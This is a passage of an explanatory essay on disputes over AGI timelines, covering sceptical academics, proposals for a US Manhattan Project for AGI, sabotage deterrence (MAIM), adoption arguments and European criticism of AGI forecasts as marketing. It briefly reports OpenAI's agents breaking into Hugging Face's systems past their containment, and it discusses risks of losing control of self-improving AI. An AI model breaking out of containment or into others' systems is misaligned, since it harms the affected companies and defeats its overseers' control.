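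Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, not a computer scientist, goes further and calls the idea of AGI an illusion. He argued this in a white paper, *The Myth of AGI*, and then in a journal article, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Mueller attributes three fallacies to people who fear that AGI will destroy humanity. They assume that a machine can have general intelligence, that it would have goals and a will to survive as people do, and that superior intelligence would give it power over the physical world and human institutions.

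The first of these has the same weakness as LeCun's point about specialised humans, since a machine doesn't have to be general in any deep sense to do most jobs. The second is a fair warning about language, but a machine can cause harm without wanting anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked and that their containment was badly designed. Even on that account, software without desires broke into another company's systems. The third is the most persuasive, and resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power. But all three are about catastrophe, and whatever a person thinks of them, they could still expect AI to do most office work by 2030.

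### Forecasts that avoid the word

Forecasters can answer the conceptual objection by replacing AGI with a specific event, such as the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder or a METR time horizon of a month. Moll and MacAskill's bet is on economic growth and doesn't mention intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, so the best forecasts already follow their advice in this respect.

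An event can be roughly dated even if the term for it is vague. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, but nobody puts it in the fifteenth century. Vagueness makes a forecast useless only if reasonable definitions imply dates that are further apart than the dates in dispute. Legg and Hassabis define AGI very differently, but the dates implied by their definitions are only a year or two apart. The gap could be decades between the Nature commentary and Marcus, who thinks the discussion of AGI's risks becomes relevant only when AI can outcompete human scientists.

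However, specific milestones also have measurement problems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wary even of ARC, a set of puzzles meant to test general reasoning, because companies may compete for the top score. The Automated Coder is harder to game but also harder to observe, since no company is likely to lay off all its engineers to test whether it could do without them. Readers also tend to interpret a forecast of any milestone the forecasters define as "AGI by 2027".

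### Academics who expect AGI soon

Not all academics reject short timelines. The Nature commentary gives the shortest timeline possible. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, both warn that AI could become dangerously powerful, and Bengio contributed to the AGI chapter of the AAAI report. Their warnings don't set a date, but neither of them treats the prospect as remote enough to ignore. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, told Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that company leaders may be too optimistic about timing. He still wants governments to plan for AGI, as they would if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030.

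The sceptics also disagree about the companies' motives. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told Barfield that companies present AI as so dangerous that only they can be trusted with it, which makes everyone else dependent on them. LeCun thinks that at least Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes what he says about extinction, and calls him "deluded". He also described such talk as the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

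Ó hÉigeartaigh's simpler explanation for the gap between universities and companies is that optimists about current methods are more likely to join the companies. If so, the academics who remain are more doubtful as a group, and a survey in which two thirds of respondents are academics would find more doubt than a survey of AI companies even if everyone had seen the same evidence.

The field's own history also helps explain academics' caution. According to the ethics and safety chapter of the AAAI report, AI went through several "winters" after promising too much, and its researchers learned to leave speculation about the future to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that gatekeeping against unpopular ideas also contributed to the field's long neglect of neural networks. LeCun was among the few who kept working on them, so he has been right before when most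 of his field disagreed with him. Most of the academics in the AAAI survey agree with him about scaling.

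## National security analysts on the AGI race and a Manhattan Project

A government that thinks a rival might build AGI first has to decide now how to respond, even if the date is uncertain. Since 2024, some Americans have called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. National security analysts have opposed this, some because they doubt that AGI is near and others because they think it is near enough that such a programme could provoke a war.

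### Two proposals for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI famous in June 2024 with his 165-page manuscript *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "IV. The Project", he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He called it "an insane proposition" that Washington would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

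Aschenbrenner thought the government might hire the AI companies, much as it hires Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than take them over. In his scenario, the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He argued that start-ups couldn't stop Chinese spies from copying their models, and that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He thought companies racing each other would handle the dangers worse than officials would, though he wasn't sure officials would handle them well.

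Aschenbrenner meant this mainly as a forecast. In February 2020 almost nobody in America took Covid seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expected AI to change Washington's mood just as suddenly. The idea surprised most of his friends in San Francisco, who had never considered it. So he was accusing people there of a kind of parochialism too, for assuming the government would not get involved.

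The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

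The Commission defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half of the definition matches the common use of the term, while the second describes something close to superintelligence. A programme could achieve the first and still be years away from the second. The recommendation included no date for either, so the commissioners weren't endorsing a short timeline, though a race makes little sense without some urgency.

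Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to consist of contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, acknowledges that people in Silicon Valley's AI scene had discussed one for years before Aschenbrenner wrote about it. A critic could fairly call it a Silicon Valley idea that spread to Washington. But the report's main concern is that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and counter-intelligence officers can investigate that wherever the idea came from.

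Money would probably not be the main obstacle to a national AGI project. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* found that such a project could carry out a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, a scale Epoch had previously studied as a possibility for the end of the decade. It also found that the project would cost less per year, as a share of GDP, than NASA did during the Apollo programme. Just pooling existing computers under one organisation would save about a year.

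### The danger of false urgency

Trent Kannegieter was among the first to object, two months after Aschenbrenner's manuscript appeared. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that leaders who think a contest is existential and will end within a few years can rationalise almost anything to win it. In the Cold War, fear of communism ruined the lives of many innocent Americans, and the theory that countries would fall to it like dominoes helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War.

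The AI measures he feared included nationalising laboratories, keeping out foreign researchers and banning certain large models. Each might be necessary if AGI were three years away. But if it were thirteen years away, these measures could drive away the people and stifle the collaboration needed to make AI safe, and governments would have wasted a decade they could have used to build trust with each other.

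Kannegieter thought that 2027 was too early for AGI because of unsolved technical problems. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the same thesis, but Kannegieter didn't attribute short timelines to San Francisco's culture.

False urgency can do harm, but that is not evidence that the urgency is false. A government that waited and then learned that China had AGI would have made the opposite mistake. Kannegieter's warning is most useful for deciding which measures to take first, because some are much easier to undo than others. Officials who bought too many chips could sell them or use them for weather forecasting. If they expelled Chinese-born researchers, many would go to work in China and never come back.

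### A bomb has a finish line

The physicists of the Manhattan Project knew what they had to build, and a test explosion in New Mexico in July 1945 showed that they had built it. The Commission's programme has no equivalent test, since nobody could check a machine against the sharpest human minds at every task. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likens the contest with China to the space race, which Americans regard as having ended on the moon. Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argued in Lawfare in May 2026 that AI has no such finish line. They accept that an American lead brings some benefits, but argue that talk of a race leads officials to treat these as imperatives instead of weighing them against the costs, as they would for any other technology.

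The atomic bomb was also a single product with a secret design. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, suggests that AGI might instead be "intelligence on tap", which thousands of industries would combine with their own tools and knowledge. Most military technology works like this. Steel goes into both tanks and saucepans, and an army can keep its tank designs secret without running the steelworks. Similarly, the Pentagon could classify an AI system that plans submarine patrols and leave the company that trained the underlying model in private hands.

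Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and expects competitors to copy AGI as well. It puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from a range of 12 to 14 months, even though Washington had steadily tightened controls on chip exports as the gap shrank. In June 2026, Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a history of Google DeepMind, estimated the gap at eight months on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*.

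Someone who expects recursive self-improvement would answer that a short lead might be enough. If automated research sped up progress tenfold, a country with a three-month lead could make what would previously have been 30 months of progress before its rival began to accelerate. The argument from copying therefore holds only if the speed-up is modest, or if the rival can steal the improved models as fast as the leader makes them.

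### An invitation to sabotage

The objection that takes AGI most seriously comes from Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts that an explosion in AI research is possible. Their example resembles Schmidt's company with a million AI researchers, and they point out that even if such a workforce sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

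A rival government that believed this would have two reasons to stop an American project. Success might let the United States dictate terms to everyone else, and if the project's staff lost control of the AI, the disaster could reach China too. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider such a loss of control highly likely if anyone lets AI research proceed as fast as it can.

The project would also be an easy target. The paper describes a compound in the American desert, which satellites could see and missiles could reach, and where a large fraction of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China might start by quietly corrupting a training run, and if that failed, it could attack the data centre itself. The paper cites a precedent with the roles reversed, since the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

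"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the United States and China are already restrained by the threat that each could sabotage the other's AI projects, and that this could continue. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, governments would have to tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

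A race might also make officials careless. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he could accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a government afraid of losing to a rival would tolerate a more than 10 percent chance of losing control of AI.

The argument depends on short timelines, because no government would risk a war to stop a project that might achieve something in thirty years. It therefore does not dismiss those timelines as parochial. Wang was also an insider. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, six weeks before the paper came out, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The paper does recommend that America compete, for example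 by making more of its own chips and drones, but it also proposes a standoff in which nobody dares to pull ahead, which is hard to reconcile with winning a war.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports some aspects of deterrence but identifies several weaknesses. Sabotage could slow AI development but probably couldn't stop it permanently, and every threat of sabotage risks a military confrontation. If companies learned to protect themselves well against hackers and saboteurs, the only threat left would be a missile strike. Better security at the laboratories, one of Aschenbrenner's top priorities, could therefore make the standoff more dangerous.

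Either side would also struggle to know when to act. Seismographs can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but a data centre where AI is designing its successor looks the same from above as one where it is answering everyday questions.

### The argument that adoption decides the contest

By August 2025 Schmidt had moved to a different objection. He and Selina Xu published a New York Times op-ed titled "Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America". According to SFist, they wrote that nobody can be certain how soon AGI will arrive, and worried that the industry had become so enamoured of AGI that it was neglecting existing technology. They noted that Chinese farmers compete to see who can improve a harvest most with AI, and asked why American farmers don't.

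Schmidt and Xu accused Silicon Valley of parochialism, explicitly so in their title, but they objected mainly to its priorities. Schmidt's own estimates for AGI remained only a few years longer than his colleagues'. Someone can expect AGI in 2030 and still want farmers to use today's AI in 2026.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, developed the argument in Foreign Affairs a few weeks later, in an essay that Vandenbroeck reposted as *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*. They wrote that the country that invents a technology often doesn't gain the most from it. Nikolaus Otto, a German, built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early carmaker was Ford, an American company that succeeded because of how it made cars. Nobody captured the world market for engines or stopped others from improving them.

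Horowitz and Kahn concluded that the United States should prepare for a long contest with China and focus more on adopting AI. The government could train its employees to use AI, update its data systems and spend billions of dollars on buying AI, especially for the Pentagon. Private firms might then adopt AI too. Horowitz and Kahn cited industry surveys in which 88 percent of AI pilot projects never reached production, often because the AI didn't fit the firm's systems or the problem it was supposed to solve.

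Horowitz and Kahn also doubted that superintelligence was imminent, partly because GPT-5 looked to them like a normal advance. They blamed AI executives for exaggerating, and reported that Sam Altman had told Trump before his second inauguration that AGI would arrive during Trump's second term. They didn't attribute belief in short timelines to life in San Francisco. Even if their forecast proved wrong, their advice would still be useful, because clean data and trained staff would also help the Pentagon use AGI.

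The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power mainly through how widely each country adopts them. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to America's success in spreading machine tools across many industries and training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.

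Ding has argued, however, that China is considerably better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, and that people who judge its strength by patents and research papers overrate it. If he is right, China has historically been weak at adoption, even though many American analysts hold it up as a model.

Other Washington analysts have reached conclusions similar to Horowitz and Kahn's. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, welcomed the absence of the term AGI from Trump's AI Action Plan. It called AGI an arbitrary term, "relevant perhaps to industry insiders", which is a mild form of the parochialism charge (CNAS, 2025). Another CNAS commentary, published nine days earlier, had argued that America would not beat China just because OpenAI's models scored higher than DeepSeek's on benchmarks (CNAS, 2025).

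Mallaby uses the term "singularity delusion" for the belief that the first company whose AI can write its own successor will move so far ahead that nobody can ever catch up. He associates this belief particularly with Anthropic. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects organisations to adopt even a brilliant model slowly. The country would also need enough data centres and electricity to run the model for everybody, which is a different problem from building it.

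### What China is trying to do

Much of the argument about adoption rests on the claim that China isn't really racing to AGI. China's official "AI Plus" initiative supports this claim to some extent. It aims for widespread use of AI in particular industries by 2027 and for AI to be part of the country's infrastructure by 2030. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* gives the targets as 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These are goals, and the percentages depend heavily on what officials count as adoption.

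Mallaby saw some of the results when he visited four Chinese cities in March 2026. Cameras with AI now inspect the underside of the bullet trains between Shanghai and Beijing, a job mechanics used to do by crawling beneath them. AI sensors measure river pollution so reliably that a city downstream can pay a city upstream to keep the water clean. His hosts presumably chose what to show him, and a camera company would be expected to emphasize uses for cameras, but he found the same emphasis on applications at several companies.

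Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that China is also investing in AGI. Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones, which also suggests that Chinese companies are trying hard to keep up with the frontier, whatever the government's plan emphasises.

Export controls make China's intentions harder to judge. A country that can't buy enough of the best chips has good reason to concentrate on using modest models well, even if its leaders badly want AGI. China's present emphasis on applications is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with as many chips as the United States, though it is better evidence that Beijing doesn't expect to lose everything by coming second.

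### How the belief took hold in Washington

The political scientist Henry Farrell is more interested in how American officials came to believe in the race. In Programmable Mutter, he describes a "New Washington Consensus" of four claims: that competition between the United States and China matters more than anything else, that AGI is around the corner, that whoever gets it first will probably win, and that America's great advantage is its control of advanced chips. Farrell thinks Schmidt did more than anyone else to shape this consensus. He also mentions Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which combined arguments about the importance of AGI with detailed studies of weak points in China's chip supply.

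The four claims support one another. Restricting chip exports to China reduces American firms' sales, damages relations between the two countries and encourages China to make its own chips. Those losses look small if a self-improving AI is about to give America a permanent scientific lead. Farrell suspects that the hope of such a system was the most important part of the bet behind the restrictions, and the journalist Graham Webster found support for this when he interviewed former Biden officials. If the hope is false, America will have accepted these losses for little gain, while China builds the solar panels and batteries that other countries want.

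Farrell comes close to calling the belief parochial, although he describes two communities on opposite coasts coming to share it. His history doesn't settle whether the chip controls were wise, because an official who thought AGI was decades away might still want to keep the best chips out of Chinese missiles and surveillance systems.

Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, is much harsher. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) compares predictions of AGI to religious prophecies about the end of the world, with a chosen few who upload their minds to the cloud. He also calls much of it bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech that aims to persuade without regard for the truth. He directly accuses "arrogant technologists" of this, but blames a much larger group for spreading their stories. Defence contractors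 and the Pentagon offices that buy weapons also benefit when people fear that China or Russia will get superintelligence first, so they have at least as strong a financial motive to believe in a race as people in Silicon Valley do.

Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", if AGI means a single system that outdoes people at every kind of thinking. His main reason is that computers "don't give a damn", as the philosopher John Haugeland put it. Lindsay applies this to the military's model of a decision, in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. Sensors now do much of the observing and automated weapons can do much of the acting, while AI fills in missing information. But somebody still has to judge what the fighting is for. For example, AI could estimate how many refugees would be on a bridge at noon, but a commander would have to decide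 whether destroying the bridge was worth their lives.

That is a good reason to keep people in charge, but it doesn't justify near-certainty about 2041. A machine that doesn't care about anything could still write better code and better war plans than any human officer. Lindsay's practical worries are more persuasive, and few of them depend on his forecast. He fears that leaders will overestimate their automated weapons and end up in long wars, that officers will forget how to think without AI, and that a collapse in AI investment could cause a financial crisis while China is preparing for a possible war over Taiwan.

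### Preparing for something uncertain

Supporters of a government project don't need to be certain about AGI. Kuiken said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Two months after the Commission's report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that startled American investors and officials. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, said he worried less about a lack of regulation than about being "asleep at the switch" while China pulled ahead.

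In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human abilities within a decade and argues that existing strategy is inadequate for it. He divides opinion into "boomers", who deny where AI is heading, "doomers", who expect it to end in catastrophe, and "groomers", who hope to prepare humanity for it. In a fictional scenario set in 2030, American and Chinese systems invisibly destroy each other and the world's technology. He uses the scenario to make the reasonable point that an officer who waits for proof may have no time left to plan.

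As a rough calculation, suppose that losing a race to AGI would cost the United States the equivalent of ten years' output, and that a crash programme would make losing one percentage point less likely. The programme would then be worth a tenth of a year's output, several times the annual cost suggested by Epoch AI's comparison with Apollo. It would still look worthwhile even if the chance of AGI were quite low. But if it also made an equally costly war one percentage point more likely, the benefit would disappear.

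The case for a crash programme therefore depends much more on its side effects than on its price or the exact date of AGI, which is why the warning about sabotage matters so much. Kannegieter's worry also applies here, because almost any measure will seem justified if the potential loss is "the free world's very survival", as Aschenbrenner put it.

Cheaper preparations have fewer of these problems. A government could help AI companies protect their models from theft, which would be worthwhile whether the thieves wanted AGI or a program for hacking banks. Mallaby wants a federal agency to test powerful models before their release, as the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines. He also thinks Washington worries too much about staying ahead of China and far too little about criminals getting dangerous models. Horowitz and Kahn still want officials to think about AGI, and point out that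 some of the best policies for AI today, such as investing in research and electricity, would also bring more advanced systems sooner.

The two sides disagree more about what a lead would be worth. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter in a war. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

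### What Washington has done

The government has become much more involved with AI companies since 2024, but it hasn't built anything like the project Aschenbrenner predicted. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked his predictions in May 2026 and found that the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to set up such a project.

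In early 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project", according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (Nolan, 2025). The closest thing to one was the Genesis Mission, an executive order that directed the Department of Energy and other science agencies to adopt AI. Its first official meeting brought together 24 technology companies, according to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025). The order has more in common with Horowitz and Kahn's advice than with a race to AGI, since it directs agencies to use AI that companies have already built.

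The military moved in the same direction. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The companies remained private contractors, as Aschenbrenner had thought they might, but they kept competing with each other.

Fear of what the models could do also changed policy, though unevenly. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at cyberattacks that the administration restricted access to it. According to Mallaby, officials later allowed a wider release and then told Anthropic to withdraw the model, while leaving a comparable OpenAI model alone. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to new models for review. The review is voluntary, and the final order shortened it from 90 days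 to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) examined the commitments to slow down that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI at the White House later that month. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (2026), Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed, urged them to make safety a shared priority instead of racing for dominance. Hyams quoted a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

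On 29 September, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is weak evidence that Washington had accepted San Francisco's forecasts. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that an executive order signed the same day directs federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind, and leaves the legal definition unchanged.

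The accord's first requirements are modest. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Aschenbrenner expected the laboratories to join a national project in the same spirit as their voluntary promises to the White House in 2023. So far they have made more promises but have not joined such a project, though the period he named for it runs until 2028.

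## European critics on AGI as American marketing

Officials in Brussels have also repeated AGI forecasts from San Francisco. European critics responded that talk of AGI is American marketing, and that governments are spending public money and electricity because of it. The critics make a strong case about how officials used the forecasts, but a weaker one that the forecasts are wrong.

### Two sentences in a budget speech

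In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. On 20 May, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she replaced "some expect" with "we expect". She said that when governments negotiated the current EU budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year."

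Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU decides how to use 90 percent of its budget in advance, and she wanted more room to respond to surprises such as floods and new technology. Her argument depended only on the future being uncertain, so she didn't need a confident prediction about 2026. In her next sentence, she said it was "simply impossible to determine" where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period.

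The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed an access-to-documents request asking what the prediction was based on. The answer took about three months, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and the academic Yoshua Bengio.

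On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported 73 signatories from Europe, Britain and North America. Within a week there were more than 200. They came from fields including computer science, psychology and sociology. A Czech blog post, peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), quotes the letter at length. The signatories called the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and warned that the Commission was adding to a speculative bubble. According to Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025), they also thought relying on such claims would make it harder for the Commission to regulate the companies.

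The letter names Amodei, Huang and Altman but leaves out Bengio. Its complaint about profit doesn't fit him, because he doesn't run an AI company and has spent years warning about the technology. Walter Ferri does mention Bengio in his L'Indipendente article, and points out that the other three have an obvious financial interest. He is otherwise harsher than the letter, and accuses von der Leyen of acting as a megaphone for Big Tech's promotional messages.

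A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). That is a much weaker claim than the one in the speech. The ICCL then found that at least one link in the Commission's disclosure had come from ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman (RTÉ, *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*). The Commission said its staff use AI every day but always with human oversight.

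### A statement can be marketing and still be true

The signatories claimed that the executives' statements are marketing, that they are inaccurate, and that the Commission shouldn't rely on them. The first and third claims could be true even if the second is false. If the head of a drug company says that its new pill halves the risk of a heart attack, his statement is marketing even if he believes it, because it will sell pills. No regulator should approve the pill because he said so. The pill might still work, and the regulator would need a trial to find out.

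The same applies to Amodei, Huang and Altman. Their positions as executives are enough to show that their forecasts serve as marketing, and that a government should check them before spending money on them. The signatories needed evidence about AI to show that the forecasts were false. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, they said no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. This was too strong, because METR was already publishing its measurements by then, although tests made up largely of software tasks are a poor guide to reasoning in general. They also complained that the executives offered no "formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast, and the same standard would rule out the older expectation of 2050.

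The forecast is hard to judge even with hindsight, because von der Leyen said only that AI would "approach" human reasoning, and a system could do that for years without reaching it. MLex, however, summarised the speech as a claim that AI would reach human-level reasoning.

### What the forecasts cost

A week after the letter, Kris Shrishak of the ICCL and Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that claims about AGI were already shaping European policy. They quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also quote Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who said in a speech about making Europe less dependent on foreign technology that machines now surpass humans in intelligence. He also endorsed Huang in that speech.

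The costs the critics cite are real, but most have little to do with AGI. The Commission's own generative AI project, GPT@EC, will cost about €7 million over three years, a small amount for an institution of its size. It runs on cloud contracts for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. ChatGPT appeared more than halfway through that period, so AI hype can't explain most of the bill.

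Expectations about AI may affect how much electricity Europe's data centres use. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and around Dublin their share had already reached 48 percent in 2023. Ireland's environmental regulator has warned that the country is not on track to meet its 2030 emissions target. Data centres also store photographs and run ordinary websites, but much of the planned growth is for AI, and a government that expected less from AI might approve less of that growth.

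Shrishak and Birhane could have cited a much larger sum. At the Paris summit, von der Leyen announced €20 billion for four AI "gigafactories", huge computing centres for developing "the most complex AI models", according to Fortune (2025). That is nearly 3,000 times the cost of GPT@EC. If today's methods can't get close to AGI, Europe may have bought far more computing power than it needs.

They also object to the European Commission's "AI first" policy, under which organisations consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions. They say this imposes AI on people "regardless of merit". The Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) is milder. It encourages organisations to adopt AI "while evaluating its potential benefits and risks" and to build on European products. It puts about €1 billion towards projects such as cancer screening centres and factory robots, which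 would be worth considering regardless of AGI. Only 13.5 percent of EU businesses were using AI when the Commission published the strategy, so its main concern was slow adoption. The part on defence is more speculative, citing an expectation that the most advanced models could bring "strategic and military superiority".

Shrishak and Birhane make a financial version of the parochialism charge. They attribute the belief that AGI is near to the commercial interests of technology executives and the credulity of politicians, and don't say that life in San Francisco produced it.

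### Promises that nobody can test yet

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves offers a theory of how talk of AGI keeps attracting money even though no one has delivered AGI. Ordinary hype builds up around a product and fades when the product disappoints. If a company promises a better insulin, a trial will show whether it has one. "Deep hype" is a long-lasting pattern of promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so the promises are nearly impossible to check now.

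Belsunces Gonçalves, a researcher at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, thinks vagueness helps the promoters of AGI. Because nobody has settled what AGI means, an investor hoping for cures and another hoping for cheap labour can both fund the same company. The money pays for better chatbots, and people take these real improvements as a sign that the larger promise is on track, which makes it easier to raise more. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up. Governments afraid of missing out then hold back regulation or support enormous projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre plan.

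The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep this going. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to count AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits, a financial target rather than a technical description. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. People fill these gaps with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls sociotechnical fictions, stories that others mistake for facts because they come from within science and technology.

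Warnings about AI can serve as marketing, just as promises can. Altman has warned the US Senate about the dangers of advanced AI, while another of his ventures, Worldcoin, offers a digital identity system for a world full of AI. He is selling a remedy for a problem that his other company, OpenAI, is helping to create.

The marketing theory fits distant promises better than short timelines, which are much easier to test. Demis Hassabis has said that after AGI people will "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", which probably nobody alive today will be able to check. Von der Leyen's critics had to wait only 19 months, until the end of 2026, to check her prediction.

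Belsunces Gonçalves says promoters of AGI often shift their dates to suit funding cycles and competition, but one of the paper's own examples doesn't fit this pattern. In 2011 Shane Legg gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. His forecast is still close to that date fifteen years later, after the founding of OpenAI, the release of ChatGPT and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

A bigger weakness is that almost anything counts as deep hype, including both hopes and fears, and both near and distant dates. Someone who sincerely expected and feared AGI would say much the same things as someone who was only raising money, and the theory gives no way to tell them apart.

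The paper also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible. It cites several researchers who agree and mentions others who think language models already qualify as AGI. The mechanism it describes could spread a true belief as well as a false one, so it doesn't show whether this belief is true. Belsunces Gonçalves does make the charge of parochialism outright, connecting AGI with the "Californian Ideology" and with technology investors who see democratic regulation as an obstacle.

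James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, makes a similar charge in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine. He calls the warnings of Altman and Elon Musk "politics masked as predictions". He notes that since the mid-twentieth century, people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. In his view, such a date is near enough to justify investment now but too distant for anyone to be held accountable.

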